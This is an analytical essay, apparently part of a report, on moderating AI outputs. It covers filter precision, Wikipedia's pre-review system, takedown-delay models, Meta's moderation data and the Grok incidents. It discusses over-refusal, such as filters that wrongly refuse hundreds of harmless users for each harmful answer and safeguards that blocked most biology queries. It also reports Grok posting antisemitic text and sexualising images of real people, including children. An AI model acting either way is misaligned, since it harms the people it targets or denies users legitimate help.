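If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests blocked by even a very accurate filter will be harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and refuses 0.05% of all exchanges, the rate that Anthropic's two-stage weapons classifiers reached on live traffic. The filter would refuse 5,000 exchanges, of which at most 10 would be harmful. The number of harmful exchanges and the 95% figure are invented.

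$$\text{refusals} = 10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 5{,}000$$

$$\text{correct refusals} = 10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{9.5}{5{,}000} = 0.19\%$$

The filter refuses about 5,000 people, and 9 or 10 of those refusals are correct. It wrongly refuses about 525 people for every harmful answer it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the answer would have done.

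Test scores are a poor guide to this burden because test sets contain far more harmful material than real traffic. About 44% of the answers in Li and colleagues' data are harmful, so a guard that wrongly stops 2.3% of harmless answers can still be right about 97% of the answers it stops. In the example above, the same error rate would cut off about 230,000 harmless answers to catch 9 or 10 harmful ones. Real conversations are probably easier to judge than test cases, many of which researchers chose for their difficulty. But a provider cannot know its real rate of wrongful blocking until it measures the guard on its own traffic.

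A refusal is also weak evidence against the person who received it. If the company suspended everyone its filter refused, more than 99.8% of the suspensions would be mistakes. Reviewing all 5,000 refusals by hand, at a minute each, would take about 83 hours.

A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose the company ran another filter on the 5,000 refused exchanges, with the same accuracy but independent mistakes. It would uphold about 9 of the correct refusals and only 2 or 3 of the wrong ones, raising precision from 0.19% to about 78%. Real filters fall far short of this because they make similar mistakes. If one classifier wrongly flags a question about snake venom, the next probably will too. FreoStream's second model helps because it considers the likely rest of the answer, which the first did not.

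### Why some users get most of the refusals

Refusals affect some users more than others. Suppose 1% of the 10 million exchanges concern toxicology and infectious disease, and all 5,000 refusals occur among them. The refusal rate in those subjects is 5%, so a pharmacology student who asks 20 such questions in an evening should expect one refusal, while someone who uses the chatbot only for recipes and cover letters would never get one.

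A low average blocking rate can hide how often a small group of users, such as biologists, is blocked. In 2026, Claude Fable 5's launch safeguards stopped almost all biology queries but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, because most people don't ask a chatbot about biology. Anthropic eased the restriction in August.

Passing these requests to a weaker model reduces the harm but makes it harder to measure. A student with a simple question may get an equally good answer from Claude Opus 5. A researcher who chose Fable 5 for a difficult analysis loses the extra ability they wanted, and may not be able to tell how much worse the replacement answer is. An estimate that treats every fallback as a full refusal would overstate the harm, but one that counts only outright blocks would miss most of it.

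A company could give a clearer account of its refusals by publishing refusal rates by subject. It could also have specialists judge a random sample of refused requests and report how many were harmless. Fable 5's overall session rate doesn't provide either figure.

### Review before publication on Wikipedia

Tran and colleagues studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that had adopted FlaggedRevs, a system that hides newcomers' edits from readers until a person has reviewed them. Editors with a good record skip this review. On German Wikipedia, for example, they need at least 300 edits to be exempted automatically.

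The researchers compared the 12 months before each edition introduced the system with the 12 months after. They fitted a model of monthly activity:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_w\,(\text{edition} \times \text{time}) + \beta_1\,\text{on} + \beta_2\,(\text{on} \times \text{time}) + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is the outcome, such as the number of edits in a month, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The term $\beta_w$ gives each edition its own existing trend, so that an edition that was already shrinking does not make FlaggedRevs look harmful. "On" is 0 before FlaggedRevs starts and 1 afterwards. $\beta_1$ measures the immediate change in the outcome when FlaggedRevs starts, and $\beta_2$ measures any change in the trend afterwards.

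The researchers counted an edit as bad if another editor later reversed it. The number of bad edits visible to readers fell by 1.78 standard deviations among editors without accounts, and by almost the same amount among people making their first edit from a new account. The researchers used standard deviations so that small editions would count as much as large ones. The unit does not convert into a percentage, but 1.78 is close to the fall of 2 standard deviations that would occur if a monthly count dropped from one constant level to another halfway through the two years.

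The system kept bad edits from readers, but the share of edits that others reversed did not change measurably in any group. Some theorists had expected people to take more care if they knew a reviewer would look at their work first, but the study found little sign of this.

Critics feared that review before publication would drive contributors away. Edits by people without accounts fell by 0.626 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues write that this result does not survive their correction for multiple tests, but their reported p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625. Edits by first-time account holders barely changed, and the fall across all editors was too small to distinguish from chance. Newcomers became slightly less likely to return, with the return rate dropping by about 2% among registered newcomers whose first edit was not published.

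The method could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller losses. The study also had no comparison group of editions that kept the old system, and the 17 communities may have adopted FlaggedRevs because they thought they could cope with it. Still, the study is good evidence against the prediction that participation would collapse.

The delay depends heavily on the number of reviewers. German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 people with review rights, and edits from users without accounts waited a median of two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped new editions from adopting the system because of technical problems and the staff time it required.

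These results apply best to AI material that a company or community publishes, such as machine-written encyclopedia articles or videos in a public feed. A two-hour delay does little damage there, and site operators can exempt creators with a good record. The study suggests that operators could hold newcomers' posts for review without losing most of their contributors. But they would need enough reviewers to keep up with AI tools, which can produce posts much faster than volunteers can write encyclopedia edits.

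The Wikipedia study is much weaker evidence about private chatbot answers. Wikipedia readers can still see the previous version of an article while a change waits for review, but a chatbot user has nothing to read unless the provider offers something like Fable 5's weaker fallback model. The study's participation results also concern volunteers who want their work to appear in public, and a paying customer waiting for an answer may leave sooner.

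Tran and colleagues also did not measure how often reviewers rejected good edits. FlaggedRevs delays every edit from an untrusted user, good or bad, so the main burden on a careful newcomer is the wait. An output classifier usually causes a careful user almost no delay, but when it wrongly blocks an answer, no one approves the answer later.

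## How much harm is done before a report is acted on

When a post spreads quickly, most of the harm has usually been done before a platform acts on a report. If a post gets half of its remaining views every two hours, it has already had 87.5% of its views after six hours. Recent laws and agreements give platforms a day or two to act. Removal within that time mainly helps with content that people keep finding for weeks, such as a fake nude that appears when someone searches for the victim's name.

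### The half-life model

The cost comparison used $s$ for the share of a reported output's harm that happens before its removal. A simple way to estimate $s$ is to assume that every view does the same harm and that views fade at a steady rate. If half of the remaining views occur every $h$ hours, the share that has occurred by time $t$ is:

$$s(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/h}$$

The table gives this share for three half-lives.

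| Half-life of views | Removed after 6 hours | Removed after 24 hours | Removed after 48 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 hours | 87.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 12 hours | 29.3% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| 7 days | 2.4% | 9.4% | 18.0% |

Time to removal starts when a post appears, so it includes the time before anyone reports it. If a user reports a post four hours after it appears and a moderator removes it two hours later, the time to removal is six hours.

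In the earlier cost example, "strong" reports meant that only 10% of the harm happened before removal. With a two-hour half-life, the platform would have to remove the post about 18 minutes after it appeared. With "weak" reports, half the harm happened before removal, which means the post was removed after two hours. If removal took a day instead, reports would prevent almost nothing, and pre-screening would be the better choice above about 6.3 units of harm instead of 8.6. The change is modest because the weak reports prevented only a quarter of the harm.

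Research on Facebook around the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol suggests that short half-lives are realistic. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) reports that, during the baseline period, half of the posts that Facebook removed were gone within about 21 hours of publication, but engagement with a post (likes, comments and shares) grew and faded much faster. Facebook then took nearly a week to implement one policy change, which probably delayed the removal of 995 posts by several days. Those posts received over two million engagements in the meantime, and removing them prevented less than 1% of the total.

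In the half-life model, 1% of views remain after about 6.6 half-lives. If Facebook removed the 995 posts three days after publication, their half-life was less than 11 hours. This estimate is rough because it treats engagements as views, and people may keep reading a post after they stop commenting on it.

### Takedown delays on five platforms

The best data on how long illegal posts stay online come from the European Union. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, collected the 2024 records in which a platform gave illegality as its reason for acting. They measured the time from a post's publication to its removal and fitted a curve to the share of posts still online after $t$ days:

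$$P(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the average delay before removal.

| Platform | Records | Average delay, $\tau$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The researchers call these estimates optimistic because the curve gives little weight to posts that stayed up for a very long time.

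The delays also varied by type of harm. On TikTok, the average was one day for child endangerment, six for intimate images shared without consent and 54 for fraud. YouTube's high overall figure mostly reflects copyright, which accounted for about 92% of its records. YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days.

An average delay can make removal look less effective than it is, because some posts come down much sooner than others. If removal times follow the curve above and views have a half-life of $h$, the expected share of views that occur before removal is:

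$$\bar{s} = \frac{\tau}{\tau + h/\ln 2}$$

With an average delay of six hours and a half-life of two hours, this share is 68%. It would be 87.5% if the platform removed every post at exactly six hours, but the platform removes some posts within minutes. With TikTok's average delay of six days, the share would still be about 98%.

Truong and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much removing illegal posts reduces users' exposure to them. They built a network from Twitter data, with 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links. Simulated users posted messages or reshared ones from their feeds, favouring those that were recent, popular and appealing. At each step, the program deleted randomly selected illegal posts from every feed, at a rate that matched a chosen average delay before removal. The researchers ran 70 simulations for each setting and compared them with 70 in which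 nothing was removed.

When the average delay before removal was under nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content in feeds, the number of times users saw it and the number of users who saw it by about 95% or more. When the delay averaged one day, views and viewers fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had almost no effect on how much illegal content was circulating.

These results favour slow removal much more than the half-life model does. With a two-hour half-life, removing every post at nine hours would prevent only about 4% of views. The results probably differ because simulated posts reach new readers through resharing, so much of their audience arrives late, whereas the half-life model assumes views are most frequent at the start. The Facebook research measured real engagement and found that it faded quickly, so the simulation may overstate how many views removal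 at nine hours would prevent on a fast platform. The simulation also assumed that illegal posts are no more appealing than legal ones. If they are more appealing, slow removal allows more harm than in the simulation.

More than 99% of the entries in the EU database cite a platform's own rules instead of the law, so the study by Truong and colleagues covers a small and possibly unusual part of all removals. It also leaves out X because X's data contained suspicious patterns.

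Slow review of user reports probably explains little of the delay. Most platforms told the EU that their median response time after a notice was under 24 hours. The researchers infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the post. If so, hiring more moderators to answer reports would not shorten the delay much, because the platform does not yet know about the post.

### Posts that provoke other posts

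Counting the views of one post leaves out the harm from the posts it provokes. A racist message may attract racist replies, which attract more. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) modeled this as a self-exciting point process, in which each event makes further events more likely.

The model's two main quantities are a post's potential harm, which is the number of harmful "offspring" posts it generates, and its half-life, which is the time by which half of those posts have appeared. The half-life is based on new harmful posts, not views.

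A small calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose each harmful post directly provokes $n$ others on average, with $n$ below 1. The original post then leads to this many in total:

$$n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-n}$$

If $n$ is 0.9, the total is nine. Now suppose the platform removes every harmful post, including the offspring, after a delay of $\Delta$. Each post has time to provoke only:

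$$n_\Delta = n\,(1 - 2^{-\Delta/h})$$

With a delay of three half-lives, $n_\Delta$ is about 0.79 and the total falls from nine to 3.7, a reduction of 59%. For a less provocative post, with $n$ at 0.3, the same delay reduces the total by only 17%. Late removal therefore reduces the total by the largest percentage for content that provokes the most imitation.

Schneider and Rizoiu also found that moderation could reduce harm from the most harmful content, even on a platform as fast as Twitter. In their summary, *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content* (2023), they put the reduction at up to 50% when moderators act after 24 hours.

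That figure is a best case, and in the small calculation the benefit depends on removing the replies too. If the platform removed only the original post after three half-lives, it would prevent 12.5% of the offspring, however provocative the post was. A platform that waits for a separate report on every reply may end up closer to 12.5%. The model also counts harmful posts rather than the damage they do to readers, so it is better evidence about a pile-on of abuse than about one fake photograph.

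The 24-hour delay came from an interpretation of EU rules at the time. Truong and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously" but sets no number of hours.

### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, where users can mention it in a public thread and get a public reply. In July 2025 the account posted antisemitic text, including praise for Hitler. xAI deleted posts and said that, since learning of them, it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts". The company thus promised pre-screening after post-hoc oversight failed.

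xAI later explained that a faulty update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist views in users' posts. Suppose Grok posted harmful replies at a constant rate during that time, and each had a half-life of two hours. Even if xAI had deleted all of them the moment it withdrew the update, about 82% of their views would already have happened.

The check that xAI promised was specific to hate speech. Six months later, Grok caused a much larger scandal with images.

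### Three million sexualised images

On December 29, 2025, X launched a feature that let users ask Grok to edit pictures. Many used it to undress real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images by January 8, 2026.

The group used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Applying that share to the whole set gives an estimate of 3,002,712. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which the group scaled up to about 23,000.

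If the sample was random, chance alone would change the three-million estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes could cause larger errors than chance in both estimates, especially where the software had to estimate a person's age or determine whether clothing made a picture sexual.

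The total also isn't a count of illegal images. The CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the pictures may show adults who asked for them. The estimate also doesn't include how many people saw each image.

The New York Times (2026) separately reached a lower figure, conservatively estimating that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The newspaper covered nine days instead of 11 and did not count images of men or children, so the two estimates are compatible.

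At the CCDH's figure of about 190 sexualised images a minute, judging them one at a time after a report would take a huge staff. If a moderator needed one minute per image, X would need about 190 people working at every hour, or about 570 in eight-hour shifts. Even if X had removed every image 24 hours after Grok made it, about 273,000 would have been online at any moment.

The company could do far more by changing what Grok would produce. X restricted image generation to paying users on January 9 and announced on January 14 that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. At the average rate, an effective block one day earlier would have prevented another 273,000 sexualised images.

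The block was not fully effective. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

Removal of the existing images was also slow. On January 15, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly visible in posts on X, though each was at least a week old. One was a child's before-school selfie that Grok had edited to show her in a bikini. If the same share of the estimated 23,000 images of children remained, about 6,700 were still public. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after posts were removed, the images stayed accessible to anyone with their direct web addresses.

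### The British and European investigations

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on January 12, 2026. The Online Safety Act requires X, among other things, to make illegal content easy to report and to take appropriate action on complaints. Ofcom says these duties have applied since March 2025. The case therefore concerns how X handles reports as well as whether it should have prevented the images from appearing.

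During February and March, Ofcom researchers tested X and Grok with accounts that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, and began deciding whether X broke the law. It had also found that some users could reach pornography without verifying their age, but X changed its systems, and Ofcom chose to monitor that problem separately.

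X has since blocked people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content through the Grok app. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* notes that anyone can get around this with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

The European Commission is investigating X under the DSA and has not reached a decision. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the failure began well before anyone could report an image. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services in advance. X never considered Grok in its three annual reports, although it had built the chatbot into its platform, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people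 for most of 2025.

A separate EU ban on AI tools that create fake nudes took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators do not enforce the existing ones. The pace of the two investigations supports that concern, because neither had produced a finding on X's liability just over 11 months after the image scandal began. Neither could therefore have limited the spread of the original pictures. A fine could still lead X and its competitors to check images before releasing them.

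### Legal deadlines

The main American law on the subject is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It covers intimate images published without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. A platform that receives a valid request from the person shown or their representative has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the process, so this duty was not yet in force when Grok made its three million images.

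Under the half-life model, removal prevents at least half of the views only if the half-life is at least as long as the time to removal. Suppose a student finds a fake nude of herself 12 hours after a classmate posts it, and the platform takes the full 48 hours to act. With a half-life of 12 hours, about 97% of the image's views happen during the 60 hours it is online. The platform has met the deadline, but nearly everyone in her class may have seen the picture. The British 48-hour rule for intimate images has the same limitation, although hash matching can stop later uploads of a picture already reported.

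In May 2026, Ofcom accepted X's commitment to tighter targets for reviewing reports of hate speech and terrorist material. X must review reports from its dedicated British reporting tool within 24 hours on average, measured over three months, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Both targets measure the time from report to review, not removal.

If review times followed the same kind of curve as the European takedown data, an average of 24 hours would mean that X reviewed about 86% of reports within 48 hours, so the two targets are about equally strict. With a two-hour half-life for views, around 89% of a post's views would then happen before removal, even if a user reported it the moment it appeared and X removed it immediately after review. That share would rise to 99.98% if every post waited exactly 24 hours, so the lower figure again comes from the reports that X handles quickly.

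In October, Ofcom announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles these user reports. X met both targets, and response times appeared to have improved since the start of the year. Ofcom plans to check the data with its own tests, but it still had serious concerns about how well X removes illegal material. According to Punto Informatico, the same content seems to return after removal, and Ofcom received mixed accounts of whether X was keeping its promise to work with outside experts.

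These problems can occur even when a platform responds quickly on average. If someone uploads the same video ten times and X removes each copy 12 hours after a report, X's average response time looks good even though the video is almost always available. The targets also leave out content that nobody reports.

### Why regulators hesitate to demand faster removal

A one-hour deadline would prevent much more exposure than a 48-hour one, but it would give moderators less time to decide whether a post is illegal. A platform that faces fines for missing the deadline has an incentive to delete doubtful posts. France passed a law with a 24-hour deadline, but its Constitutional Council struck down the requirement because platforms would have had to judge legality themselves, without time to wait for a court. Germany gave platforms 24 hours for obviously illegal content and seven days for other cases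 until the DSA replaced those limits.

Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms remove obvious cases immediately and temporarily reduce the visibility of doubtful ones. Suppose a user reports a post after two hours, when it has received half of its expected views. If the platform immediately cuts its distribution by 90%, the post can gain at most 5% of its expected views during the review, however long that takes. People could still find a wrongly reported post by looking for it, but its author could lose most of the audience, so a platform would need more evidence than a single complaint.

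Platforms could also act before any report by checking the few posts likely to spread widely. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* recommends human review of these posts before they attract much engagement. This would not help the student with the fake nude, because a picture seen by only 30 people can ruin her week. Predicted audience size is more useful for choosing which false news to review than for choosing which intimate images to review.

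### What late removal can still prevent

The basic half-life model is too pessimistic about content that people find through search. Such content often has a short burst of attention followed by years of occasional views. If a share $b$ of the views comes from the burst, with half-life $h_1$, and the rest comes from search, with half-life $h_2$, the formula becomes:

$$s(t) = b\,(1 - 2^{-t/h_1}) + (1-b)\,(1 - 2^{-t/h_2})$$

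Suppose 80% of the views of a fake nude come from an initial burst with a half-life of two hours, and 20% come from searches for the victim's name, with a half-life of 180 days. Removal after 48 hours is too late for the burst but still prevents about 20% of all views. Removal after 90 days prevents 14%. Each later view may also do more damage, because an employer or a new partner is more likely than a stranger to search for the name.

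YouTube's European records suggest that old content remains a problem for the people in it. The average delay for privacy violations was 2,362 days, or about six and a half years. Because this delay starts at publication, it doesn't show how long YouTube took to answer complaints. Many people probably asked YouTube to remove videos that had been online for years, because others could still find them.

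Late removal also helps when an output affects each new reader separately. If an AI-written page gives the wrong dose for a child's medicine, and ten parents a day read it, correcting the page after a month protects everyone who reads it afterwards. The same is true of a scam advert that keeps reaching new victims. For content like this, $h$ is long, so a two-day response prevents most of the harm.

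Post-hoc flagging does very little about harm that happens quickly. If a fake video of a gunman at a railway station causes an hour of panic, deleting it that evening doesn't help anyone hurt in the rush to leave. Fake tickets for a concert that same night pose a similar problem.

Removing an output cannot retrieve copies that people have saved or undo what someone has learned from a private chatbot answer. But a victim whose classmates have all seen a fake nude may still want it taken down, because while it is online, any of them can show it to someone else.

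## How many harmful outputs users report

Even a same-day removal depends on somebody reporting the output, and most people who see a harmful output probably don't report it. The best large-scale evidence comes from Meta, which in January 2025 stopped searching Facebook and Instagram for less severe violations and began waiting for reports. Over the next six months, its automatic removals of harmful content fell by 17.8 million, while removals that followed a report seem to have risen by only half a million. Private chatbot conversations probably produce even fewer reports, because the only person who can report an answer may want it or believe it.

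### Meta's results after January 2025

Meta's change is a natural experiment. It altered the company's approach on a known date, so outsiders can compare the periods before and after. The removal counts below come from EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). The changes in proactive rate (the share Meta found before any user report) come from Social Media Today, which doesn't specify whether they are percentages or percentage points. The remaining figures are Meta's own, and the latest are from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

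| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct removed | 7.4 million (Q1 2024) | 3.4 million (Q1 2025) |
| Bullying removed | 7.9 million (Q1 2024) | 5.1 million (Q1 2025) |
| Proactive rate, bullying | Baseline | Down 12% (Q1 2025), down 20% (Q3 2025) |
| Proactive rate, hateful conduct | Baseline | Down 7% (Q1 2025) |
| Prevalence of bullying, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (Q4 2024) | 0.07–0.08% (Q1 2025) |
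| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (Q4 2024) | About 0.09% (Q1 2025), 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Enforcement mistakes, US | Baseline (Q4 2024) | Down about 50% (Q1 2025), down over 75% (Q2 2025) |
| Precision, Facebook | 80–90% for both platforms (December 2024) | Over 90% (Q3 2025), about 91% (mid-2026) |
| Precision, Instagram | As above | Over 87% (Q3 2025), about 92% (mid-2026) |

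Meta removed much less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that the 3.4 million items of hateful content removed were the fewest since 2018. Engadget attributes that count to Facebook alone, while EMARKETER attributes it to both platforms. Not every fall in removals reflects the new approach. Spam removals on Facebook dropped from 730 million to 366 million in a single quarter, but spam tends to arrive in large waves.

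Meta presented the fall in mistakes as a success. But Social Media Today and SMEX (2025), a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, both objected that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement doesn't improve:

$$\text{mistakes} = \text{removals} \times (1 - \text{precision})$$

If precision stayed at 85% and removals fell by half, mistakes would also fall by half, so the first-quarter result doesn't require any gain in accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a later drop of more than 75%, measured weekly, which is harder to explain this way. If removals had halved, the error rate would also have had to halve, from 15% to about 7.5%.

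Meta's worldwide precision of 91% to 92% in mid-2026 also suggests some improvement on its rough estimate of 80% to 90% in December 2024. The worldwide figure doesn't directly check the American one, and Engadget says Meta did not explain how it calculated the latter. Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to policy. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

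### Why steady prevalence is weak evidence

Precision covers only what Meta removed. Prevalence, the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content, shows whether more harm reached users. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of views, so in principle it includes posts that nobody reported. Prevalence was steady for most types of violation in the first quarter of 2025, which seems to suggest that Meta could stop looking for many violations without exposing users to more of them.

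However, Meta loosened its hate-speech rules at the same time, and it measures prevalence against the rules in force. Suppose hateful posts account for 0.02% of views, and the new rules allow posts that make up a third of those views. If the share for all hateful posts then rises to 0.03%, Meta still reports 0.02%, because it counts only two-thirds of those views. SMEX argues that this makes the figures from before and after January 2025 incomparable.

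Meta also changed how its reviewers label the samples. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed most of that quarter's increase in bullying on Facebook to new training and review procedures. In March 2026 it announced that later reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. The figures for 2024 and 2026 are therefore based on different rules and different methods of measurement.

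The measure leaves out many of the bullying cases that depend most on user reports. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that Meta counts only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of context. A cruel reference to a classmate's dead brother might look harmless to a reviewer. If the classmate never reports it, Meta will not remove or count it.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the clearest exception to the steady pattern. Its prevalence roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, acknowledging that looser enforcement let more of this content reach users. It attributed the latest increase to real-world events. Labelling changes between these two increases also affected the category, so it is not possible to say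 how much each cause contributed to the tripling.

### Abuse of members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made, studied users' posts directly. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) gives the fullest account of the study. CCDH collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives in the six months before and the six months after Meta's moderation change. It classified the comments with two OpenAI models, checked the results by hand, and found the classifications about 79% accurate.

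Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the share that was abusive grew much less than the count. The last two columns below show that share.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
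| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1.09% | 1.39% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

Bullying rose only in line with the number of comments, while threats and hateful conduct became about 1.7 times as common per comment. This is roughly what one would expect if the loss of automatic filtering mattered. Software had always struggled to detect bullying, so withdrawing it would change little there, but it can recognise an explicit call to hang a politician.

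Politics could produce much of the same pattern. The earlier period covered a presidential election and the later one a new administration. Meta also began recommending political content more widely, which may have shown politicians' posts to more hostile strangers. Comparing comments on the same politicians' posts on another platform over the same months would help separate the effect of Meta's policy from a general rise in anger. The CCDH study as described had no such comparison.

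If the 79% accuracy figure means that 79% of the comments the software labelled abusive were abusive, the true counts would be nearer 19,000 and 62,000, with the same ratio between them. But the ratio could also be wrong if the software made different kinds of mistakes in the two periods.

A similar study by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that antisemitic harassment increased nearly fivefold on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. According to The Jerusalem Post (2025), the study examined 337,763 comments from January 1 to April 7, 2025. The sample begins only about a week before Meta announced the change, so the baseline is very short.

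Meta answered the CCDH by saying that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both claims can be true. Prevalence is an average over everything people see on the platform, so a few tens of thousands of comments about 100 politicians would barely change it. The average also doesn't show how much hateful conduct a congresswoman sees in the replies to her own post.

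Ynetnews also reports that many of the comments the CCDH highlighted disappeared shortly before it published the study. WIRED had already sent Meta examples. If Meta removed the comments because of those examples, post-hoc flagging worked, but only after a campaign group and a national magazine had done the reporting.

### A rough estimate of the reporting rate

Meta's removal counts better show how far reports replaced the filters. Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Ynetnews adds that "public reports" rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. These were probably removals that followed a report, because 3 million reports in six months would be only about 16,000 a day across platforms with billions of users.

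On that reading, removals after reports made up about 3% of the shortfall:

$$\frac{3.5 - 3.0}{35 - 17.2} = \frac{0.5}{17.8} \approx 2.8\%$$

This measures only indirectly how many harmful posts users report. Some of the missing removals would have been mistakes, and others would have been of posts that Meta's new rules allow. Users may also have reported posts that Meta then left up. Still, reporting would look effective only if these explanations accounted for almost the entire shortfall. In the earlier cost comparison, users flagged half of all harmful outputs even when reports were "weak". Reports could have replaced half of the correct removals that Meta's filters stopped making only if no more than 1 million of the missing 17.8 million were correct.

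If users report 3% of harmful outputs and half the harm from each happens before removal, reports prevent only 1.5% of the total harm. In the worked example, pre-screening then becomes worthwhile when the harm equals about 6.4 wrongful refusals, down from about 8.6.

Counts of reports are also hard to interpret. According to figures relayed by Social Media Today (2026), reports of bullying and harassment on Facebook in the European Union fell by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of hate speech fell by about 19%. Facebook may have had less abuse, but people may also have used the platform less or given up on reporting.

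Meta could measure the reporting rate directly with the sample it already uses to estimate prevalence. For each rule-breaking post in the sample, it could check whether anyone had reported it within a day or a week. The result would depend on the reviewers' judgement, but it would include posts that users did not report. Publishing the rate for each type of harm would show where waiting for reports is reasonable.

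### One reader instead of a thousand

A public post can get reported even if very few people bother, because it has many readers. Suppose each reader has a probability $a$ of reporting a harmful post and decides independently. After $v$ people have read it, the chance of at least one report is:

$$1 - (1-a)^v$$

If each reader's chance $a$ of reporting a harmful output is 0.5%, a harmful post with 1,000 readers has a 99.3% chance of at least one report, and one with 20 readers has a chance of about 10%. A private chatbot answer has one reader, so its chance is 0.5%. Harmful private answers would be as likely to be reported as the widely read post only if almost every user who received one reported it.

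Users who want to report a harmful output may also struggle to find out how. *"I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy"* (Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago, 2025) examines the moderation policies of 14 web-based generative AI tools. The policies described moderation in broad terms but usually gave little detail on how it worked in practice. They were also unclear about how users could help with moderation or appeal a decision.

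The researchers then read discussions of these tools on Reddit. Users often said the systems blocked harmful requests, but many were frustrated by wrongful blocks and the lack of support afterwards. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample, and someone who received the harmful answer they wanted has little reason to mention it. The study is therefore better evidence of unclear procedures than of how often moderation fails.

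Measured reporting rates for chatbots are scarce, and the closest figures cover feedback of any kind. In *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) annotated conversations from a standard public collection and found that as many as 30% contained explicit feedback in the user's own messages, such as a correction or a complaint. People are evidently willing to object when an answer annoys them, but they do so in the chat, so the company learns of their objections only if it looks for them.

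A provider could run software that searches conversations for users' objections. This would pick up a customer who types "that number is wrong, I just called it" but never presses the thumbs-down button. It wouldn't pick up a harmful output if the user saw nothing wrong with it.

### Why the one reader stays silent

Users who asked for a harmful output, such as a fake nude of a classmate, have no reason to report it.

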